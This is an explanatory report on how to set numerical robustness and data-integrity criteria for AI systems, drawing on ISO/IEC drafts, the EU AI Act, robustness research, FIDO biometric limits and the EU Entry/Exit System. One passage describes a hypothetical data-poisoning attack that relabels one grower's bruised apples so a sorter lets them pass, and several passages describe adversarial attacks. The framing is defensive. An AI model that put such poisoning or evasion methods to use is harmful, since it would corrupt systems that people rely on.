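# Setting numerical robustness and data-integrity criteria for AI models and their training data

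## What a numerical criterion for robustness or data integrity contains

A numerical criterion for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a rule that uses a number to separate acceptable from unacceptable results. People who build, buy or approve AI systems need such criteria for the state of the training data and for robustness, the ability of a system to maintain its performance when its inputs or conditions change. Training data are the examples from which the system learned its task.

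Suppose a supplier describes a system as "95% robust" and its training data as "99% clean". A buyer cannot decide whether these figures are high enough without knowing what the supplier counted, which test cases it used, and what result would have been too low.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patient data for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000 (a hallucination is a statement that the software makes up). The two thresholds are the same number, and a hospital that saw only these figures could not know how "critical" differs from "severe", or whether the 100,000 were summaries, sentences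 or patients. The attorney general's office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate"; the company denied this and admitted no wrongdoing. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) explains that Pieces must now disclose what any such metric means and how it arrived at the figure. According to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, it can instead hire an independent auditor.

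Such disclosures help a hospital understand a figure, but to act on it, the hospital also needs to know what figure would be too poor and how sure it must be.

### The four parts of a criterion

A usable criterion consists of a measure, the data and conditions for the measurement, a threshold, and a rule for deciding under uncertainty.

A measure is a defined way of turning observations into a number, and the word "robust" does not specify which measure to use. For example, suppose a camera system sorts apples into sound and bruised. It sorts 900 of 1,000 test apples correctly in normal light. In half the light it sorts 855 of the same apples correctly, getting 70 wrong that it had right before and 25 right that it had wrong. The supplier could truthfully report that the system kept 95% of its performance (855 is 95% of 900), that it sorted 85.5% of the apples correctly in half the light,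 that it gave 90.5% of the apples the same answer in both lights, or that its performance dropped by 4.5 percentage points.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) include two of these calculations in a draft standard on neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). A tester can measure performance with and without the change and subtract, or can count the share of test cases that pass a particular test, such as whether the answer stays the same. The choice matters because a test for unchanged answers counts repeated wrong answers as passes, including those for 75 of the 905 apples that got the same answer twice.

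The figure also depends on the test data and conditions. The same camera may do far worse at a quarter of the usual light than at half. An average can hide poor performance under one condition. A system that passes every test under nine kinds of change, but only half the tests under a tenth kind, still scores 95% if each kind counts equally. A buyer whose packing hall has that tenth problem gets a system that fails half the time. The source of the test cases matters too, because photographs that the developers used in training will inflate the score.

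The threshold is the value that separates acceptable from unacceptable results. It depends on the intended use, so a juice factory and an exporter of table apples may set different thresholds for the same machine. It must also be set before the test, as the ISO/IEC draft requires. Otherwise, someone could see the result and then pick a threshold that it passes.

Chance affects the results of small tests more than those of large ones. A supplier can report 95% whether its system passed 19 of 20 tests or 9,500 of 10,000, but one more failure would have lowered the first result to 90% and the second only to 94.99%. A decision rule fixes in advance how the buyer treats this difference, for example by accepting a system only if the whole margin of error lies on the right side of the threshold. The rule should also cover repeated tests. In the workflow in ISO/IEC's (2021) overview of robustness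 testing, a team that misses its objective returns to an earlier step, where it may change its metrics or plan new tests. That is sensible during development, but a buyer should ask whether the 95% came from the first test or the sixth, since a supplier who tests often enough may pass by luck.

### Robustness and accuracy

In the same overview, ISO/IEC define robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under ...". Nobody can test a system under all circumstances, so a criterion has to specify particular changes to the input or conditions under which the system is tested. Each of these changes, whether accidental or deliberate, is called a perturbation.

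Robustness is separate from accuracy under normal conditions. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes performance, which concerns how well a system works in typical conditions, from robustness, which concerns what happens to that performance in unusual or unwanted ones. Suppose model A sorts 98% of apples correctly in normal light and 80% in half the light, while model B sorts 90% and 88% correctly. Model A is more accurate in normal light and model B is more robust, so which is better depends on how often the light is that dim. If 60% of the apples are sound, a third model that calls every apple sound will be right 60% of the time in any light. Its performance never drops, but it can't tell sound apples from bad ones. A limit on the performance drop therefore needs to be paired with a minimum for normal accuracy.

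How well a percentage measures robustness depends on what causes the change in the input. Accidental changes, such as the hiss of a cheap microphone when a customer talks to a speech recogniser, occur with some regularity, so a test on many realistically noisy recordings gives a fair estimate of how often the system will fail.

Deliberate perturbations come from someone who wants the model to fail, such as a spammer who misspells words to get a message past the filter. Changes to images can be very small, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that people often find them difficult or even impossible to detect. A pass rate of 95% over random changes gives little assurance against an attacker, who searches for a change among the other 5% and can then reuse it.

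A shift in the domain of use, the range of inputs and conditions for which the makers intend the system, can last until somebody notices it, whereas background noise may end with the phone call. In ISO/IEC's example, a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany starts to receive Austrian speakers. Nolte and colleagues mention a hospital's move to a new X-ray machine, which can change the format or look of the images. A shift can also be just a new mix of familiar inputs. If a recogniser gets 96% of women's sentences right and 90% of men's, it scores 93% with equal numbers of each but 91.2% when four speakers in five are men, although no recording has become worse.

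### Data quality and data integrity

"Clean" has even less of a fixed meaning than "robust". Data quality is how well data meet the needs of a stated use, so photographs from a single orchard may be good data for that orchard but poor data for a packer who buys twenty varieties. The supplier's 99% could refer to records with no empty fields, photographs that are in focus, or correct labels. A label is the answer attached to each example, such as "bruised". If the figure refers to labels, someone must have checked them against a reference, such as a second inspector's verdict, and the figure's reliability depends on that check.

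The distribution of the faults also matters. If 99% of the labels in a set of 10,000 photographs are correct, 100 are wrong. These errors may do little damage if they are spread over the whole set. But if the set contains only 200 photographs of bruised apples and all 100 errors fall among them, half of the examples that should teach the system what a bruise looks like are mislabeled.

Data integrity means that data have not been altered accidentally or without authorisation, and that there is evidence of this. The evidence includes provenance, a record of where the data came from and everything done to them since. It usually also includes a checksum, a short code computed from a file that will almost certainly differ if anything in the file changes.

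Data can have good integrity and poor quality. If an inspector in a hurry labels 300 bruised apples as sound and the archive preserves the file perfectly for five years, the checksum will match but the 300 labels will still be wrong. The reverse, good quality with poor integrity, is more troubling. Suppose someone with access to the archive switches the labels of 50 photographs, all of apples from one grower, so that the system learns to let that grower's bruised fruit pass. This is data poisoning, the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what a model learns. Every photograph still has a label, every label is one of the two permitted words, and the number of records has not changed, so the file passes every check for completeness. If the other labels are correct, 99.5% of all labels are correct, and the poisoned file meets a limit of 99%. A checksum computed before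 the change would expose the alteration, but one computed afterward would match the poisoned file.

A buyer of the apple sorter would therefore need separate criteria. The following versions use invented numbers:

| Part | Robustness | Data quality | Data integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Fall in the share of apples sorted correctly | Share of labels that match a second inspector's verdict | Number of files whose checksum differs from the one recorded at delivery |
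| Data and conditions | 5,000 apples from the buyer's own line, in normal light and in half the light | 1,500 photographs of sound apples and 500 of bruised ones, drawn at random | All training files, on the day training starts |
| Threshold | 3 percentage points | 99% | Zero |
| Decision rule | Accept only if the whole margin of error lies below the threshold, in a single test | Accept only if the whole margin of error lies above the threshold, for sound and bruised apples separately | Any mismatch stops the training until someone has explained it |

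A criterion can reasonably allow zero unexplained file changes rather than require 99% of files to be untouched. Even one unexplained change shows that somebody or something could alter the archive, and the 99% figure gives no assurance about what happened to the other 1%.

### What standards and the law supply

A buyer who would rather not invent such numbers may look for them in a standard, a document in which experts agree on rules, terms or test methods. According to ISO's guide to its publications, International Standards provide rules, guidelines or characteristics, whereas technical reports inform and specify no requirements. The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks contains both types. Part 1, the 2021 overview, is a technical report, so a supplier's claim of "compliance" with it does not show that the supplier has met any requirement. Part 2, on mathematical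 proofs of robustness, is an International Standard (ISO/IEC, 2023). Part 3 was still a draft in December 2025 and could change. Even in an International Standard, the buyer has to check the verbs, because ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A standard may also require a threshold without specifying its value.

Standards also differ in breadth, which affects the numbers they can set. A horizontal standard applies across sectors and uses, while a sector standard such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles covers one field. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds, or a way to measure robustness, for every high-risk system. It says horizontal standards should instead set out how a provider chooses metrics and thresholds and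 shows that they are suitable. Requirements for particular sectors or types of system can then add detail.

A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and that the EU then cites in its Official Journal. A provider who follows it has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. The Commission explains that authorities must then prove that the provider does not conform. The JRC researchers say that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give this presumption.

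The law behind these standards is the EU's AI Act, which is also horizontal. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An apple sorter is unlikely to qualify, but software in a medical device can. Articles 10 and 15 set requirements for high-risk systems but no numerical thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design these systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and resilient to attacks, including data poisoning. According to the Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, data sets must be relevant to the system's purpose, representative enough for it and, "to the best extent possible", complete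 and free of errors. The explanatory passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* shows that lawmakers counted labels as part of the data.

The Act does not define robustness either. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as dividing disturbances by cause, with paragraph 4, on robustness, covering unintentional ones and paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covering intentional ones. ISO/IEC, by contrast, count resistance to deliberately misleading inputs as part of robustness. A supplier could thus call a system robust in the sense of Article 15(4) without having tested it against any attacks, so a buyer should have the contract name the perturbations. The division also affects training data. Article 10 covers labels that a tired inspector got wrong, but if an intruder introduced the same errors, Article 15(5) would apply as well.

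## Whether one robustness threshold can hold for every task

The AI Act leaves each provider to decide what level of robustness is "appropriate". A legislator could end this uncertainty by requiring that no high-risk system lose more than five percentage points of its normal performance under a perturbation. Nobody has enacted such a rule, but it would address real complaints.

### The case for a common number

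If one threshold applied to every task, a buyer could easily compare two offers, because both suppliers would report the same quantity against the same limit. An auditor could check a product without first judging whether the supplier's threshold was sensible, which requires knowledge of radiology for one client and recruitment for the next. A firm with six employees would save the weeks it now takes to choose and defend a threshold.

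The best argument for having a parliament or a standards committee fix the threshold is that a developer that sets its own can choose one it already expects to pass, even if it has to commit to it before the test. If its system lost seven points in every trial run, it can set a limit of eight and pass the formal test honestly.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, find the same problems in the AI Act. They argue that its general wording burdens providers with interpreting it, leaves room for arbitrary choices and may lead to superficial compliance. They don't want a common threshold, but a defender of one could make the same criticisms. The defender could add that laws often set simple limits that don't suit everyone. Countries keep a voting age of 18, for example, because it is easy to know and check, even though it fits some people badly. Similarly, one limit that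 is too strict for some systems and too lax for others might still be better than many limits that suit the suppliers.

The comparison with the voting age works only if the number refers to the same thing each time, as a person's age does.

### Measures without a common unit

Developers of speech recognisers use the word error rate, which is the number of words the system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the speaker said. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count. Developers of tumour detectors use the detection rate, the share of real tumours that the system finds. Engineers who prove robustness mathematically may report a perturbation radius, the size of the largest input change for which the answer provably stays the same. For a photograph, this might be two brightness steps out of 255 on every pixel. A limit of five percentage points on how much performance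 may worsen can apply to the first two measures, but not to a radius measured in brightness steps.

Setting the limit as a relative change doesn't solve the problem. If a speech recogniser's word error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the supplier can correctly say that it kept about 95% of its accuracy (90 is 94.7% of 95), and a critic can correctly say that its errors doubled. A limit of "no more than 10% worse" would pass the system if applied to accuracy but fail it if applied to the error rate.

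Even with a single measure, one threshold can favour the less accurate system when systems start from different levels. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two models tested on a new set of photographs. One falls from 80% accuracy to 75%, the other from 90% to 76%. The first would meet a five-point limit on the drop and the second would far exceed it, although the second is more accurate on both sets.

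Taori and colleagues do call the first model more robust, and they devised a measure that separates robustness from accuracy. They plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinary models on the new photographs against their accuracy on the usual ones and fitted a line. A model's effective robustness is the distance between its actual accuracy on the new photographs and the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

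effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − accuracy predicted from the usual photographs

If the line predicts 72% for a model that scores 76%, the model's effective robustness is four percentage points. This is a fair way to compare models, but fitting the line requires dozens of models that do the same task, and the line holds only for that task and that change. A hospital choosing among three tumour detectors has too few models to fit one.

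A small drop in performance can also have a bad cause, since a model that makes little use of its instructions will do well on a test of robustness to wording. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a robustness test for models that control robots, changed the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instructions and other conditions. New wording reduced performance less than almost any other change. The paper concludes that the models may rely less on the instructions than expected and rely on the image instead.

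### Whether robustness carries over

The legislator's rule refers to "a perturbation" without specifying which one. This would not be a problem if a system that withstands one perturbation usually withstood the others.

In 2020 Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. They ran 204 models that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large public collection, under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used existing photographs with added noise, blur or simulated fog, or with attacks, which are changes designed to cause errors. Others used unaltered photographs from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce the original test set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the artificial tests predicted natural performance perfectly. For effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.24 with the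 artificial corruptions and −0.05 with the attacks. A high score on artificially altered photographs was therefore a poor predictor of how well a model would handle new ones. The researchers note that these results are averages over many alterations, and that a particular alteration may still predict a particular natural change. For example, models trained to resist attacks coped better than expected with small differences between neighbouring video frames.

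Making a model more robust to one perturbation can make it less robust to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a simple task in which a classifier must decide whether the answer is +1 or −1. The classifier has one strong clue, a value that usually equals the answer, and many weak clues, each only slightly correlated with the answer. One attacker can change every clue by a tiny amount, and another can change a few clues by a lot.

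Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with an average of 0.02 in the direction of the answer and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that adds them up is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who shifts every clue by 0.04 in the wrong direction moves the average to −200, and the classifier is then right only about 2% of the time. That shift would barely change the strong clue, which is +1 or −1. But a classifier that relies on the strong clue fails when the other attacker changes that one value by 2, though the same change to a weak clue would barely affect the sum. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier for this task has an average error of at least 50% under the two attacks, which is no better than always answering +1. They call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

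The researchers acknowledge that real data are less tidy. The conflict was milder in their experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, where a model trained against several types of attack usually made 5–10% more errors than a model trained against one type and tested on it. One digit model seemed to resist three types of attack, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that did not use its gradients, the internal signals that many attacks follow.

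Both papers studied image classifiers that are now old, but newer work has not removed the conflict. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, took a classifier that already resisted one kind of small pixel change and briefly trained it against other attacks, one after another. Training against small pixel changes also improved resistance to most distortions such as fog and blur, but training against most of those distortions weakened resistance to small pixel changes. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a method for withstanding three types of pixel attack at once. On 100 ImageNet categories, its model classified 73.58% of unaltered images correctly, but only 39.65% stayed correct under all three attacks. The two rival methods reached 37.52% and 35.84%.

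Language models show a similar unevenness without any attacker. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered multiple-choice questions in ways that left the right answer unchanged, and took the worst result in each group of alterations. Two commercial models from 2025 lost the following numbers of percentage points, averaged over six sets of questions:

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
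|---|---|---|
| Typos and other changes to words | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Stray characters before or after the question | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| Average of the four groups | 2.58 | 5.13 |

Under the five-point rule, Claude Opus 4.5 would pass on the average but fail on typos. GPT-5 would narrowly fail on the average but easily pass on stray characters, where it did better than Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in ordinary use. Across all the models they tested, a single alteration changed the ranking in 63% of cases. *LANTERN* (2026) likewise reports that the robustness of smaller open models depends on both the model and the data set.

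The rule would also have to specify the strength of each perturbation, and how severe a distortion looks to people is a poor guide. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) used 133 distortion settings to test models that answer questions about pictures. Severe darkening lowered the scores of nine of these models by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur", which looks like a view through textured glass, lowered them by 8.1 points. A committee that allowed at most a five-point drop under "mild" distortion would therefore fail these models on a picture that people can read without trouble.

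Artificial tests have some value for predicting real failures. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used them to choose which images to test in physical conditions. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the images by how much confidence in the right answer remained after artificial corruption, then checked which images the classifier got wrong when they were photographed from a screen or a print. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures for screens and 45% for prints, compared with 58% and 36% when images were ranked by the model's confidence on clean images. A tester with a small budget can use this ranking to decide which images to test first, but a regulator cannot infer from it that a system that loses four points in the artificial test will lose about four in a real one.

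### Equal drops and unequal harm

Even if every supplier used the same measure and the same perturbations, a five-point drop would have very different consequences for the people affected from one task to another. In an invented example, a spam filter handles 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 genuine ones in a week, and a tumour detector reads 10,000 scans, 60 of which show a tumour.

| What falls by five points | Additional errors | What follows |
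|---|---|---|
| Share of spam that the filter catches, from 98% to 93% | 500 spam messages in inboxes | Somebody deletes each one in a few seconds |
| Share of genuine messages that it delivers, from 99% to 94% | 500 genuine messages in junk folders | Some people miss an invoice or a job offer |
| Share of tumours that the detector finds, from 90% to 85% | 3 missed tumours | Three patients may start treatment late |
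| Share of healthy scans that it clears, from 95% to 90% | 497 false alarms | Healthy people worry and undergo further tests |

At four seconds per message, users spend about 33 minutes in total on the 500 additional spam messages. Few people would accept even one late cancer diagnosis to save that time, yet counting errors makes the spam filter look much worse, with 500 errors against 3.

If the rule applied to overall accuracy, the detector could pass while missing every tumour. Under normal conditions it finds 54 of the 60 tumours in 10,000 scans. If it found none but still cleared healthy scans as before, it would make 54 more errors. Its accuracy would fall by 0.54 percentage points, well within a five-point limit.

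A legislator could respond by applying the limit to the most harmful type of error, but that type differs between tasks. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through. The shop may accept false alerts to catch most thieves, although an innocent customer stopped at the door may object to that trade-off.

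The harm also depends on what happens after the error. If two radiologists at one hospital read every scan anyway, they may find some of the three tumours the software missed. If another hospital uses the software to decide which scans a radiologist reads, the scans showing those tumours may go unread for months. The second hospital therefore needs a stricter limit, even for the same product with the same drop.

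Harm can increase without a drop in accuracy. Many systems pass a case to a person when their confidence falls below a set limit, and Wei and colleagues note that a perturbation can push a correct answer below that limit. Accuracy stays the same, but someone now has to handle the case, and on a foggy day this could happen to hundreds of cases at once.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues turn such differences into a procedure for choosing a test. A provider first settles the "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must remain stable, such as the share of tumours found. It then settles the "robustness to what", the changes that the system must withstand. Three features of the context, which they call drivers, guide these choices:

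- The use case covers the field, the task and the place of use. A system for reading CT scans may have to cope with other scanner models, radiation doses and body sizes.
- The data determine which disturbances can occur at all. Images suffer from blur and noise, and text from typos and unusual phrasing. The amount and quality of the training data matter as well.
- The model has weaknesses of its own that depend on its type and training. One common training technique, batch normalisation, can raise accuracy and in some models also increases vulnerability to attack.

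Two published studies that used similar neural networks to detect disease in images show how much robustness tests can differ. One team detected kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested its system against six types of attack, mostly at several strengths. The other detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, training its system on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and testing it on images from the United States. Both reported the AUROC, which is roughly the chance that the system gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. Although they used the same measure, the first study measured the drop in performance under attack, while the second measured the drop on images from another country.

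Two research teams chose different tests, but this does not prove that the two systems needed different tests. The kidney system would also have to cope with slides from other laboratories, and a hospital might reasonably want both tests for both systems. A common list of tests is therefore more plausible than the comparison suggests, but this does not make a common threshold more plausible, because missing a kidney cancer would still cause different harm from missing a case of tuberculosis.

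Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards for the AI Act. Horizontal standards would set the terms, the principles and the minimum evidence that every provider must supply. Standards for particular fields would list the perturbations that matter there, with their causes and possible remedies, and guide the choice of tests. The European standards bodies would maintain a shared repository of good methods, suitable benchmarks and practical experience. Providers could propose new methods for it, so the guidance could be updated without waiting years for a revised standard.

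This would save a small firm much of the work, because it could start from a list for its own field. It would do less about the incentive problem, since a supplier can propose a test that suits its product and competitors may not have time to object. Tamponi and colleagues limit this risk by treating such proposals as purely informative until the standards bodies update their recommendations. They leave open who would set the thresholds for each field, so the developer may still end up choosing its own.

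### A common minimum, procedure or scale of harm

The results of Saxena and colleagues show that it is hard to set even a generous common limit, one that catches only the worst systems and leaves stricter limits to each field. They gave the same nine models two sets of questions. The answers in MMBench depend heavily on the picture, while MMMU-Pro contains professional-level questions that the models often answer from the text alone. Each model's largest drop under any setting was between 26.3 and 33.9 points on MMBench and between 5.6 and 14.5 points on MMMU-Pro. With a limit of 20 points, every model would fail on MMBench and pass on MMMU-Pro.

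The models appeared more robust on MMMU-Pro only because they had less accuracy to lose. Without perturbations, they answered 31–42% of its questions correctly, compared with 85–91% on MMBench, and the picture contributed about 12 points to their score, compared with 47 on MMBench. Pairing the limit with a common minimum accuracy would not help, because 42% is well above chance on a question with ten options but below chance on a question with two.

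A common test procedure is more likely to work than a common threshold. Everyone would test in the same way and report the results, and each field would set its own limit. This would keep most of the benefits for buyers and auditors. But a procedure that prescribes a fixed list of perturbations can become outdated. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) examines ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs that was for years the usual robustness test for image models. Newer models learn from billions of web images, many of them already blurred or badly compressed, so the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer unfamiliar to them. The researchers compared 58 models on ImageNet-C and on six distortions they designed. Scores on ImageNet-C levelled off, while the new distortions still separated the models clearly. A good score on ImageNet-C may now reflect familiarity with blur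 more than an ability to handle unexpected inputs.

A fixed list can also be too short. The preprint *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, for ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of resistance to attacks, the worst result for each model was on average 23.5 points lower under several types of pixel attack than under one. Ten models are a small sample, but the direction of the difference fits what Tramèr and Boneh found.

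A procedure could instead prescribe the testing steps and let each field choose the perturbations. The supplier would have to name the changes it expects in use, explain any omissions, test on data that the developers have not used, and publish the worst result next to the average. An auditor can check all of this without a universal threshold.

The third alternative is to set a common scale of tolerated harm and derive each task's limit from it. For example, a health authority might accept one additional missed tumour per 10,000 scans. In a screening programme where 60 of those scans show a tumour, the detection rate could then fall by 1.7 percentage points. In a specialist clinic where 300 do, it could fall by only 0.33 points. Both limits protect patients equally by the authority's standard, although the numbers differ. The scale itself is hard to set because someone has to decide how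 many false alarms equal one late diagnosis, and it would also have to cover other kinds of harm, such as hiring software wrongly rejecting a job applicant.

All three alternatives leave the legislator's strongest argument partly unanswered, because a developer could still influence the limit for its own product. The remedy is to have a buyer, a regulator or a committee for the field set the limit instead. The limit can then be 1.7 points for one system and ten for another, as long as the developer has no control over either.

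### When a single number would be justified

A single robustness threshold would make sense for a group of systems only if they met several demanding conditions. The systems would have to use the same robustness measure and perform similarly under normal conditions. The test perturbations would have to match those in actual use in kind and strength, or at least predict their effect well. An additional error would have to do about as much harm in one system as in another, occur about as often, and be equally likely to be caught by a person. The threshold would also have to separate good systems from poor ones, and continue to do so as models improve.

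A spam filter and a tumour detector do not meet these conditions as a pair, but two systems that detect the same disease on the same type of scanner, in hospitals with similar patients and staff, might. Numerical limits for single tasks depend on this kind of similarity.

A legislator who wanted one number for every task could make it a default that applies until a field sets its own limit. This would help small firms and ensure that some limit applies while committees deliberate. However, if only suppliers could ask for an exception, those with fragile but harmless products would ask for a looser limit, while the maker of a tumour detector would be happy to keep the five-point default. Buyers and regulators would therefore need the right to demand a stricter limit.

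## Numerical limits already fixed for single tasks

Phone makers can have fingerprint unlocking, a single narrow task, tested against numerical limits. Suppliers of the EU's border database can have it tested in the same way, and one maker of software that looks for eye disease had to reach preset figures in a clinical trial.

### Unlocking a device

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes standards for signing in without passwords, certifies biometric components, which combine a sensor with software that recognises a person by a finger, face, eye or voice. According to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches biometric certification program to grow industry trust*, the association wanted to ease concerns about reliability and spare business customers some of the work of checking products.

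The limits in FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) cover three errors. The false accept rate is the share of attempts by other people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of the owner's own attempts that it wrongly refuses. The third figure is the share of presentation attacks that succeed. In such an attack, someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a finger moulded from gelatin or wood glue. A component can qualify at one of four levels:

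| | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum test subjects for the first two errors | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| False accept rate | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| False reject rate | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Successful attacks, for each type of fake | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

One clause of the same document contradicts this table, giving the false accept limit as 1% for Levels 1 and 1+ and 0.01% for Levels 2 and 2+. The table is almost certainly right, because 25 people form only 300 pairs, too few to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* also gives 1% as the benchmark for a Level 2 fingerprint reader. A buyer who saw only the clause would think the laboratory had applied a limit 100 times stricter. The fingerprint reader in that article had a false accept rate of 0%, but if the laboratory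 used the minimum of 25 people, an error-free test shows only that the true rate is probably below about 0.54%.

An accredited laboratory runs the test. The vendor chooses how closely two samples must match, but that setting has to stay the same throughout so that the vendor can't use a strict setting to keep strangers out and a lenient one to let owners in. Each subject tries to unlock the device ten times while the laboratory varies the conditions, such as lighting and expression for a face or pressure and moisture for a finger, so the false reject limit includes some robustness. To find the false accept rate, the laboratory compares each person's stored attempts with everyone else's records.

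A system passes only if the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, a margin of error around the measured rate, is below the limit. In FIDO's simulation of a test with 245 subjects and 298,900 comparisons, a system could make up to 23 false acceptances, or about 1 in 13,000, and still pass against a limit of 1 in 10,000.

For the attacks, the laboratory chooses 14 types of fake, makes one of each type for 15 people and presents each fake ten times. Of the resulting 150 attempts per type, at most 10 may succeed under the 7% limit and at most 22 under the 15% limit. The system must meet the limit for each type separately, so stopping every paper photograph does not make up for a weakness against gelatin fakes.

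A working group of the FIDO Alliance owns these requirements. The current editors come from Clarkson University, Amazon, the Alliance and iProov, which sells face verification. The industry is thus setting its own limits, but a single vendor can't adjust them to suit its product. This removes part of the incentive problem that arises when each developer picks its own threshold.

Some of the limits seem to follow from the size of the test, and the requirements do not derive any of them from the harm that a false acceptance causes. FIDO's sister programme for software that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document sets a false accept limit of 1 in 3,000, or 0.033%, at its stricter level. A note beside the limit ties it to a test with 100 subjects, and an error-free test of that size supports a rate of 0.0325%. Similarly, a test in which 25 people each unlock a device once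 without an error supports a false reject rate of 6.4%, just under the 7% limit. The cost of recruiting test subjects may therefore have influenced the limits as much as any judgement about risk.

FIDO has revised its limits several times, loosening the one for false rejections and tightening the one for attacks. A draft from April 2017 allowed 3% false rejections, the 2020 version allowed 5%, and Levels 1 and 2 now allow 7%. For attacks, a 2018 draft required a success rate below 20% for most types of fake and below 50% for all of them. The 2020 version lowered this to 7%, and a year later FIDO added a level with a limit of 15%. FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1, from January 2025, as the active edition of the requirements. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that the US National Institute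 of Standards and Technology (NIST) tightened the limit on false matches in its digital identity guidance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, partly because the technology had improved.

The certificate's false accept rate measures only how often the phone accepts strangers who make no effort to look like the owner, and the attack tests cover only fakes that require little expertise. The tests include nobody under 18. Laboratories need not test surroundings that only increase false rejections, so a phone that often rejects its owner in bright sunlight could still pass.

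The way people use the device matters too. Someone who registers two fingers roughly doubles the chance that a stranger's finger will match one of them. FIDO therefore limits the number of fingers with a formula:

combined false accept rate = 1 − (1 − rate for one finger)^(number of fingers)

The combined rate may not exceed 1 in 10,000. If a vendor has supported a claim of 1 in 50,000 for one finger, it can certify the reader for up to five fingers.

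### Identifying travellers at the border

The EU's Entry/Exit System records when non-EU nationals on short stays enter and leave. The European Commission set the system's limits in a legal act, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019). The system performs verifications, which compare a traveller with one stored record, and identifications, which search the whole database.

| Check | False matches | Missed matches |
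|---|---|---|
| Verification by fingerprint | 0.05% | below 0.5% |
| Verification by face | 0.05% | below 1% |
| Identification by fingerprint | 0.1% | below 1.5% |
| Identification by face and fingerprint | 0.1% | below 1% |

The decision fixes the rate of false matches and limits missed matches at that rate, because a supplier could otherwise meet any limit on missed matches by accepting almost everyone. Even within this one system, faces and fingerprints have different limits, and the decision sets no value for identification by face alone.

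The Commission adopted the values after a committee on border systems gave its opinion. According to Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for Entry/Exit System*, the German security company secunet assisted on behalf of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. In the decision's recitals, the Commission stresses that the system depends on good biometric data, but it doesn't explain there why the limit for fingerprints is 0.5% rather than 0.3% or 1%.

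FIDO's laboratories test a product before its release, whereas the EU measures accuracy on travellers' actual data. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases, must measure it at least once a month. To count false matches in identification, the software leaves the traveller's own record out of the search, so any match it returns is wrong. To count missed matches, it includes the record and checks whether the search finds it. The process is automatic, and the operators need no access to personal data.

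This procedure also reveals a problem with the legal definition. The regulation behind the system defines the false positive identification rate as the share of returned matches that do not belong to the traveller. When a search excludes the traveller's record, every returned match is wrong, so this share would be 100% whenever the software returned anything. The 0.1% limit makes sense only as a share of searches.

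The reference for missed matches is less reliable because an impostor may have deceived the border guard. In that case the software is right to find no match, but the measurement may count this as an error. The decision therefore calls such pairs only "assumed" matches.

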